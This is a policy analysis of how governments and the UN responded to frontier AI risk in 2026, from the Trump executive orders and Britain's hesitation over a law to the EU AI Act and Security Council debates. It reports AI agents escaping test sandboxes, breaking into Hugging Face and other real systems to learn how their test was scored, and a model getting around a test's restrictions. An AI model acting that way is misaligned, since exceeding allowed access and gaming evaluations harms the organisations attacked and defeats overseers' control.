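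Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes two camps of officials who disagreed about what to do next. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still co-chaired a presidential council, saw American models as an asset to protect from American regulators. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the planned reviews to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and Wiles reportedly played down his remark. The spy agencies and the Commerce Department were also fighting over who would do the testing.

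The resulting draft let developers choose whether to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licences. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to take place on 21 May. Sacks had phoned him that morning, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Görgen adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

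Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The main change, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others in the discussions wanted it mandatory. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Treasury runs a new clearinghouse for software flaws.

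One practical argument for a shorter review period was that it would require fewer staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had enough for 90-day reviews. They cited an analyst who counted six model releases in a recent three-month span. At that rate, if every developer took part, testers would have about six models under review at any time, compared with two under 30-day reviews. But the government can hire more testers, and if a test needs three months, a shorter review would be inadequate even with fewer models to test at once.

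Commentators read the order in opposite ways. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, compared it with the administration's earlier position. CSIS, a Washington think tank, took it as proof in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that those who want faster development were still in charge. The order was a real change from January 2025, when Trump repealed every reporting duty. It was weaker than Biden's order because companies could decline testing, and narrower because the testing covers only cyber abilities, which would exclude a model that was skilled at deceiving its overseers but poor at hacking.

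The order may also not be fully voluntary. Lennett reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called its voluntarism a "fiction". Developers had reason to think that refusing the government could hurt their business. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The dispute also showed how firmly the Pentagon resisted a supplier's attempt to ban particular uses.

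The public cannot judge how the testing works in practice. The administration completed the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not released it.

### "Whoever wins with AI wins"

On 12 September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed with him. Trump responded the next day that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not specify any.

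Trump's later statements were firmer. He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). On 22 September he rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, had taken the same position at the Security Council a year earlier. A week after his 22 September speech, Trump said he would "never stifle" AI's growth. He said of cooperation with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

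On the same day, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Musk. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promises robust internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in practice means that no court can enforce it. Some of the companies were already doing some of these things.

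The signatories disagreed about the accord's purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

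Sacks replied more sharply to executives who asked for regulation, saying they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. This was a fair challenge to their sincerity. But companies, like states, can be in an assurance game, where each is willing to hold back only if it trusts the others to do the same, and a private promise gives each company little protection if the others break it.

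In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Görgen had noticed in May that model evaluation was moving from civilian testers to intelligence agencies, and the choice of Clayton continued that shift. Those agencies take cyberattacks and foreign weapons seriously, but they publish very little, which makes it harder for foreign governments to tell what the Americans have learned or how worried they are.

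### Congress between guardrails and a ban

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but its members do not always side with Trump. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump later ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws in court.

Two months after that vote, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing. Their bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Some of Trump's own followers also support testing. In May 2026 his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures urged him to make it compulsory, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

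Party leaders have been vaguer. After Amodei's appeal, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but did not want to lose the country's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow development. Superville and Tang noted that neither offered concrete steps.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has written rules and can review models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders told the Associated Press that it "doesn't take a genius" to see the case for slowing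 down (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

| Measure | What developers must do | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Report training plans and test results | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Take part in federal tests | Yes, if the developer refuses the tests |
| Trump's order (June 2026) | Nothing, though they may offer models up to 30 days early | No |
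| White House accord (September 2026) | Nothing by law, though they promise audits | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Halt advanced development until new rules exist | Yes |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only measure here that would put the United States on the highest step of commitment. The case for it is that a ban works only if it is in place before the technology arrives, and nobody can say exactly when that will be. Some employees of leading AI companies accept this reasoning. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who, speaking for himself, said he thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of the current path.

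The bill has two serious weaknesses. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which may already describe models on sale. The magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would also bind American companies before any other country had agreed to stop. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but the pause would apply even if these efforts failed. A unilateral pause would show that the United States was concerned enough to make a very large sacrifice, but if Chinese leaders had the beliefs of the unworried state in the two-state model, they would use the pause to catch up.

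Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. Reason reported in November that he wanted the next Congress to prioritize a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would leave most existing products alone and target the process most likely to escape human supervision. Deciding where recursive self-improvement begins would be difficult, because engineers who use AI to write code for the next model are already doing a partial version of it. Both proposals are unlikely to pass. The Republican-controlled Congress of 2026 struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules, according to Cappelletti.

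### What changed between the administrations?

Trump asks less of developers than Biden did, but differing views of China do not explain why. Both presidents treated China as the rival to beat, and Biden was stricter about selling it chips. If fear of China alone determined how much regulation an administration would accept, Biden should have been more reluctant to regulate than Trump.

Beliefs about the danger explain more. Biden's officials named evasion of human control as a risk in an executive order, while Trump dismisses such fears. The best evidence comes from inside Trump's administration, where views changed while the president and the main rival stayed the same. In January 2025 Trump abolished mandatory reporting. By May 2026, the frightening capability of Mythos had led his chief of staff and his treasury secretary to want a federal process for reviewing models, with no obvious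 change in America's position relative to China.

This partly supports the idea that concern causes governments to act. A government that cared only about its advantage over rivals might well have set up the same tests, because early access to a model that is good at hacking is useful to the NSA. Tests for deception or resistance to shutdown would be clearer evidence of concern about loss of control, and the June order does not provide for them.

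Advice also mattered, as the events of 21 May show. Nobody learned anything important about AI or China between the invitations and the cancellation, but Trump heard from different people. Sacks and his allies could not stop the order for long, and Trump signed it 12 days later. Axios reported that he had not been keen on the first version himself, so their calls may have confirmed an instinct more than they changed his mind. Their influence is clearest in the order's terms, which cut the review from 90 days to 30 and did not require participation.

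Voters also influence the government. Trump met the AI companies in September, five weeks before the midterm elections, partly to address Americans' fears about the technology. A promise to "self-police" suited him because he wanted to reassure the public without slowing anyone down.

### Is an American lead a safety measure?

The case for Biden's approach is that reporting test results added little work for leading developers, who were already testing their models, and let the government prepare for a dangerous ability before it became public. The chip controls also made it less likely that a short delay would let China take the lead. But the approach depended on a threshold of computing power that better algorithms would make obsolete, and it gave officials no way to act on a bad result.

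The case for Trump's approach rests on what Tan calls the "saviour premium", the benefit of having the safer side win a race that will happen anyway. The world may be safer if the winner is a company bound by American law and watched by a free press and elected officials than if it is one that answers only to the Chinese Communist Party. Trump made a simple version of this argument in Ireland, suggesting that winning would itself help deal with the risks. Amodei made part of the same argument when he announced Anthropic's slowdown, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create "significant national security risk", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

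A lead can also give developers time for safety work. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers are nine months ahead and need three extra months to make the next generation of models safe. They could do the work and still be six months ahead. With only a two-month lead, they would have to choose between safety and staying ahead. Anyone who wants careful development therefore has some reason to want the more careful side to have a large lead.

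But a lead makes AI safer in this way only if the leader gives up some of it to be cautious. Trump said on 29 September that the United States was "leading by a lot". If that is true, a 90-day review would have done the country little harm, and he had the room for caution that a lead is supposed to provide. He concluded instead that a leader has no reason to do anything. Altman came closer to using a lead this way in the same week, when OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

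Developing AI faster may not even preserve the American lead, because rivals learn from whatever the leader publishes, sells or fails to protect. American advances can therefore help Chinese developers advance too, and both countries could reach dangerous capabilities sooner with the gap between them unchanged. Chip controls avoid this problem because they widen the gap without accelerating American development, but Trump has loosened them.

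The argument is also weak diplomacy, because Chinese officials have no reason to believe that American companies would use a decisive lead for everyone's benefit. An American president could make the claim more credible by stating in advance how the United States would use its lead, such as for a fixed period of testing before each new generation of models, and then keeping that commitment while ahead.

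## What have Britain, France and the European Union said and done about the danger?

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since August 2026 its officials have been able to test a frontier model, restrict its sale and fine its developer. Britain tests models too, but only with developers' consent, and its ministers have repeatedly put off a law. France promoted AI in 2025 and raised its dangers at the UN Security Council in 2026. None of the three leads in AI, so they may have less to lose than the United States by warning about it.

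### Britain's warnings and its missing law

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models around the time of his summit at Bletchley Park a week later. He did not want to rush to regulate, because he thought a government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. The institute therefore had to ask developers for access to their models.

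The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful AI models, but it has not introduced a bill to create them. At first, the Labour government spoke optimistically about AI abroad. Britain had convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, but in December 2024 its deputy UN ambassador, Kariuki, focused on better early warning systems, peacekeeping and medical diagnosis. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, he urged the Council to approach AI "decisively and optimistically".

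In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's statement. Days later, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. The new name suited Trump's administration, but AISI's work changed less than the name suggested, since it continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

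By autumn 2026 British ministers were openly discussing loss of control again. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Three weeks earlier, in a letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) had said only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

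AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). They also said that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

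Burnham published the letter on 30 November and called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has committed that money, but much of it pays for protection against hackers, which a government with no fear of runaway AI would also want. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

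Six days after Burnham's appeal, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models if it imposed one, and that no country could pass such a law alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials also feared AISI, which gives ministers their best evidence of the danger, could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

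Many MPs want more. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has members from three parties, listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps include the lack of legal powers to access or stop a model, and the lack of controls on training and on companies' internal use of models. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

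*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October British ministers proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers may intend to keep this power in reserve, which would let them threaten an uncooperative developer without holding up every new model.

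### What the EU requires of developers

In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Commission had proposed its AI Act two years earlier to address more ordinary dangers, such as unfair software for hiring or policing. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

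The Act presumes a "systemic risk" if training a model took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must then do five things:

- notify the Commission within two weeks;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

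These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Officials can now demand documents, examine models and order changes, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

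The Act limits developers, who may sell their most powerful models in the EU only under set conditions, but it does not cap how much computing power they may use. It also exempts military and national security uses and largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. This last gap is a problem if the greatest danger comes from companies using AI to build better AI, as AISI's directors fear.

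Enforcement may also be weak. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, which could alert it to such incidents.

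The EU has loosened other parts of its programme. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and that November it proposed an "omnibus" of simplifications. The omnibus added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, but it postponed the rules on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The delays mostly help European companies that use or sell AI in these ways. The duties on frontier models, which fall mainly on American companies, took effect on time.

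The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the law as a way to address AI's risks and to give Europe a leading role in the world. The second aim gives the EU a reason to keep the Act even if officials are not very afraid of AI.

### France's change of emphasis

France tried to keep the rules for general-purpose models out of the AI Act. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that developers follow codes of conduct instead. President Emmanuel Macron argued that Europe should not regulate technology it would then fail to invent. He had a French company to protect, Mistral AI, which was months old and lobbying against the rules.

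Macron used the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. But in September 2026, when France held the Security Council's presidency, it convened a meeting on the risks of frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that expertise can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends.

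In November Macron hosted another meeting in Paris, where governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety. Its message is still partly that of the 2025 summit. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the adoption of reliable AI as an unprecedented driver of progress and says the signatories want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Macron seems to have concluded that people will not adopt AI they do not trust. A government with an AI industry can accept that much more easily than the case for a pause.

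### What can states behind the frontier offer?

These governments cannot slow the leading laboratories by restraining themselves, but they can set conditions for access to their markets. Few developers would give up the EU's market of about 450 million people. The governments can also offer testing. AISI found that two OpenAI systems could complete its hardest hacking test within five hours. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and a government without its own testers could use that expertise to check what developers tell it.

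Some of them also control parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply essential materials and equipment. So far the Dutch and Japanese governments have used this power mainly to support American restrictions on China. In principle they could supply only chipmakers whose customers accept safety tests, but that would risk a serious quarrel with Washington. The title of *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) suggests that recent cooperation has aimed to secure the supply chain instead.

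Governments could also act through coalitions. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI in June 2026, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, and three broader initiatives followed.

| Initiative | Members | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission | Mandatory testing before release; shared reports of serious incidents; exploring an international institution that could help verify compliance |
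| Paris declaration (November 2026) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | A common framework for tests; publication of non-sensitive results; means of shutting models down; early warnings |
| Manchester Compact (proposed November 2026) | G20 members, if they agree | Human control; openness about risks and incidents; independent checks; AI for good purposes and out of the hands of bad actors |

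Norway and Finland led the September call, whose text and signatories appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc (2026) wrote *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Britain, France and Japan signed softer terms in Paris seven weeks later. Developers no longer faced a call for mandatory tests. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The proposal for an institution became a promise to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

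The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is stronger than the AI Act in one respect. In it, developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which the Act barely covers. But nobody can enforce the promise, and neither Google nor Meta made it.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the Manchester Compact would include the governments that matter most. Their involvement will also make it the hardest to agree. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham announced his plan for global rules at the UN in September, along with a new AI defence partnership with the United States, whose president rejects such rules.

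### Is their concern merely cheap?

A country with no leading developer loses little if another country's model has to wait for tests. Several facts fit this explanation. Most of the September signatories have no frontier company. France resisted binding rules when they threatened Mistral, and the EU delayed the duties that burdened its own businesses while keeping those that fall mainly on American ones. None of the three initiatives includes a cap, and a cap would hurt some signatories, such as the Netherlands, by reducing demand for ASML's machines.

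But states behind the frontier could lose access to the technology. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. The EU still began enforcing its rules on frontier models a year later, accepting a real risk of economic harm. Britain faced a similar risk with a much smaller market and chose not to take it.

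The explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing. Britain and France were not obviously closer to the frontier, or further from it, in late 2026 than in early 2025, yet both had become much more willing to talk about loss of control. Their distance from the frontier helps explain which terms they would accept, but probably not why they became more alarmed.

Even a government that sincerely fears advanced AI may retreat if it has to act alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do Britain 1,000 units of harm and that a British testing law would lower its probability by 0.01 percentage points. The law would prevent 0.1 units of expected harm. If the expected harm from losing access to the best models were 1 unit, Britain would refuse to pass the law, even if it thought the catastrophe would be five times worse. If twenty countries passed the same law and together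 lowered the probability by 0.2 points, each would avoid 2 units of expected harm, and developers would find it much harder to abandon them all. There were enough September signatories to try this, but they did not promise to pass such a law at home.

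## Did the AI incidents of 2026 change what governments said at the United Nations?

The incidents of 2026 probably changed what the UN Security Council discussed more than what its leading members would accept. The Council met to discuss AI on 24 September 2025 and 23 September 2026, and the most alarming incidents happened between those meetings. By the second meeting, France and Britain had moved towards asking for rules, while the United States, China and Russia had mostly kept the substance of their positions.

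### What happened between the meetings

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from the company's closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Because nobody ordered the attack, it was a small-scale loss of control rather than misuse.

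Other incidents became public around the same time. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day of the 2026 Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Most ministers had probably written their speeches by then, so the Australian case is unlikely to have had much influence on what they said.

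Executives at two leading developers had also asked the industry to slow down. Amodei did so on 12 September, and Altman agreed with him. Governments heard this at about the same time as they learned of the incidents, so a government that became more worried could have been reacting to either.

### Three meetings with different agendas

The country that chairs the Security Council each month chooses the subject of the Council's special meetings and invites the outside experts. The subjects and experts changed from year to year, which makes the speeches harder to compare.

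The United States chaired the December 2024 meeting, which serves as a baseline. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told ambassadors there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. He expected superintelligent systems within a decade or two but thought they would "remain under our control", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). The other expert, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, asked for more public investment and a multilateral research institute.

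South Korea chaired the Security Council's debate in September 2025 and invited Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI safety. He named three risks: concentration of power, malicious use and, last, loss of human control. He asked governments to plan for these possibilities "even if their probability is small". Yejin Choi of Stanford spoke mainly about building smaller models that more countries could afford. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, listed four priorities in the debate's transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025): human control over the use of force, regulation, truthful information in conflicts and help for countries with little AI. None of the four dealt specifically with people losing control of frontier models.

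France chaired the Council in September 2026 and chose frontier AI as the subject of a meeting, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Three of the four experts ran AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The fourth was Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

A government that said little about loss of control in 2025 may have had no occasion to, so the discussion of it by ministers in 2026 is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. It is more useful to compare what they said on questions they addressed at both meetings, such as whether the world needs common rules and who should write them.

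### What Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked for

Bengio's warnings had become much more urgent. He told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. The table lists the requests by step of commitment and draws on Stanciuc and on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

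| Step | Bengio | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A common definition of incidents and a shared way to report them | Fast reporting and secure channels for sharing weaknesses and threats | A notification system for incidents that matter to global security |
| Shared tests | No specific request | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways to verify commitments |
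| Bans on particular uses | No specific request | No specific request | No use of AI to develop biological weapons |
| Conditions on development | Licences for frontier AI | Companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe | No specific request |

Neither executive appears to have asked governments to impose the slowdown that both had endorsed 11 days earlier. They may have thought it hopeless to ask while Trump was dismissing the idea. Amodei's list also includes a way to verify compliance, which states would need before they could rely on a slowdown. His example of a narrow agreement was well chosen, because Trump had offered to help enforce the ban on biological weapons the day before the 2025 meeting.

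Bengio told the Council that the companies racing to develop AI had said they would slow down if they could, and he responded, "They can." He is right that nothing physically prevents a company from stopping, and OpenAI held back a new model the following week. But a company that stops alone cannot count on its rivals to follow, so his argument is stronger when applied to the leading developers as a group. Governments could help enforce an agreement among them.

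Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked in the year's best-known incident, was less interested in restraint. He wanted developers to share full records of what their agents do, and he wanted more open-source AI. He thought the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He also warned against letting fear drive decisions. His position was closer to the Chinese and Russian complaints about unequal access than to Bengio's call for licences.

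### The United States before and after

At the 2025 meeting, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* reports. A year later he told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His second statement was a little milder, because he accepted that governments would talk and objected to where the talks might lead, but in practice both statements rule out global governance of AI.

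Kratsios also said in 2026 that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause, according to Xinhua. He had a new demand to respond to, and there is little sign that the administration was more open to a pause a year earlier.

On 25 June 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, presented a "Declaration on AI Opportunity" at a summit in Washington. He said that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes the speech as a rejection of a global framework. The American position on global governance had hardly changed by Kratsios's second appearance three months later, after the break-in, METR's report and the executives' appeals.

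This is the closest thing to a clean test in the record, but it only measures what American officials will accept from the UN. An administration that dislikes international bodies would probably reject global governance even if the incidents had frightened it badly. In the same week, it agreed with China on a line for warning of AI incidents, so it may have acted on any new worry there instead. Trump's own words suggest there was little new worry. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, reports that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and contrasts his position even with Xi's.

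### Fu Cong's proposals

China's position has been consistent since before the incidents. In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI was not a cake for a small group of people and that China opposed "discriminatory barriers" (Zhang, 2024, *AI is not a cake for a small group of people*). In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for a global consensus on governance to make AI serve good ends and benefit everyone, and referred the Council to Xi's 2023 Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*). The Initiative already contained the demand for human control.

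At the September 2026 meeting, Fu again asked for international solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This differs from Washington's position, though not opposing oversight is a weaker commitment than offering to accept inspectors.

Fu gave a fuller version on 24 November, at a Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua reports these proposals:

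- make the UN the main channel for governing technology, with a framework and standards that have broad support;
- keep AI under human control at all times, and deal with its "inherent and secondary" risks;
- stop terrorists from using new technology, and stop disinformation from disrupting peace processes;
- help poorer countries catch up, and avoid technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security;
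- leave diplomats enough time to act when machines shorten the time for decisions.

The phrase about inherent and secondary risks comes from the Chinese safety framework, and Xi had used it in July. Its use in New York suggests that Chinese diplomats were now using the specialists' vocabulary. But Fu named no test that a model must pass and no system that China would refrain from building. The last proposal may be the most useful for relations with the United States, because a crisis that moves faster than leaders can think could hurt both militaries, and allowing more time for diplomacy would not reveal which side is ahead.

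Fu does not mention OpenAI in Xinhua's accounts of either speech, but could easily have scored a political point by blaming an American company for the break-in. China may have wanted to protect the new dialogue with Washington, or it may have remembered that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had got around the restrictions of a British test in August.

### Repkin's case against the Council

Russia had doubts about the Council's role long before the incidents. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the Russian delegate argued that experts should discuss the subject in specialised bodies. Alexander Repkin, a deputy ambassador, expanded on this argument in September 2026, RAPSI reports.

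He said first that the Council gives too much weight to the West and too little to Africa, Asia and Latin America. He argued that Western states want to strengthen their lead in AI, so they might use the Council to impose their own approach on everyone. His argument has some support, since NATO members held six of the Council's 15 seats in 2026, or 40%, but make up about 17% of the UN's membership. However, Russia could veto any binding rules that the West tried to impose through the Council.

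Repkin then proposed splitting the subject between two bodies. A new UN mechanism on information security would discuss cyberattacks that use AI, and the expert group in Geneva, which had just adopted a report by consensus, would continue to discuss autonomous weapons. Specialised bodies may well do better technical work than 15 ambassadors. But neither has an obvious mandate over how a company tests its models, so the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in could be left without a forum.

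Repkin agreed that people must supervise AI but said that each state decides in practice how to do so. His examples included more reliable systems, fewer types of target, limits on how long and where a system operates, and timely intervention to switch it off. Most of these come from the debate on autonomous weapons. Limiting the types of target would have little relevance to an agent that breaks into a computer network while trying to score well on a test.

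One advantage of national control is that only the state where a developer works can easily send in inspectors or shut down a data centre. Its weakness is that other countries' safety depends on rules they did not write, as Australia's did when an American company's agent entered an Australian government system. Under Repkin's principle, Australia could complain to Washington but could not cite an agreed standard that anyone had broken.

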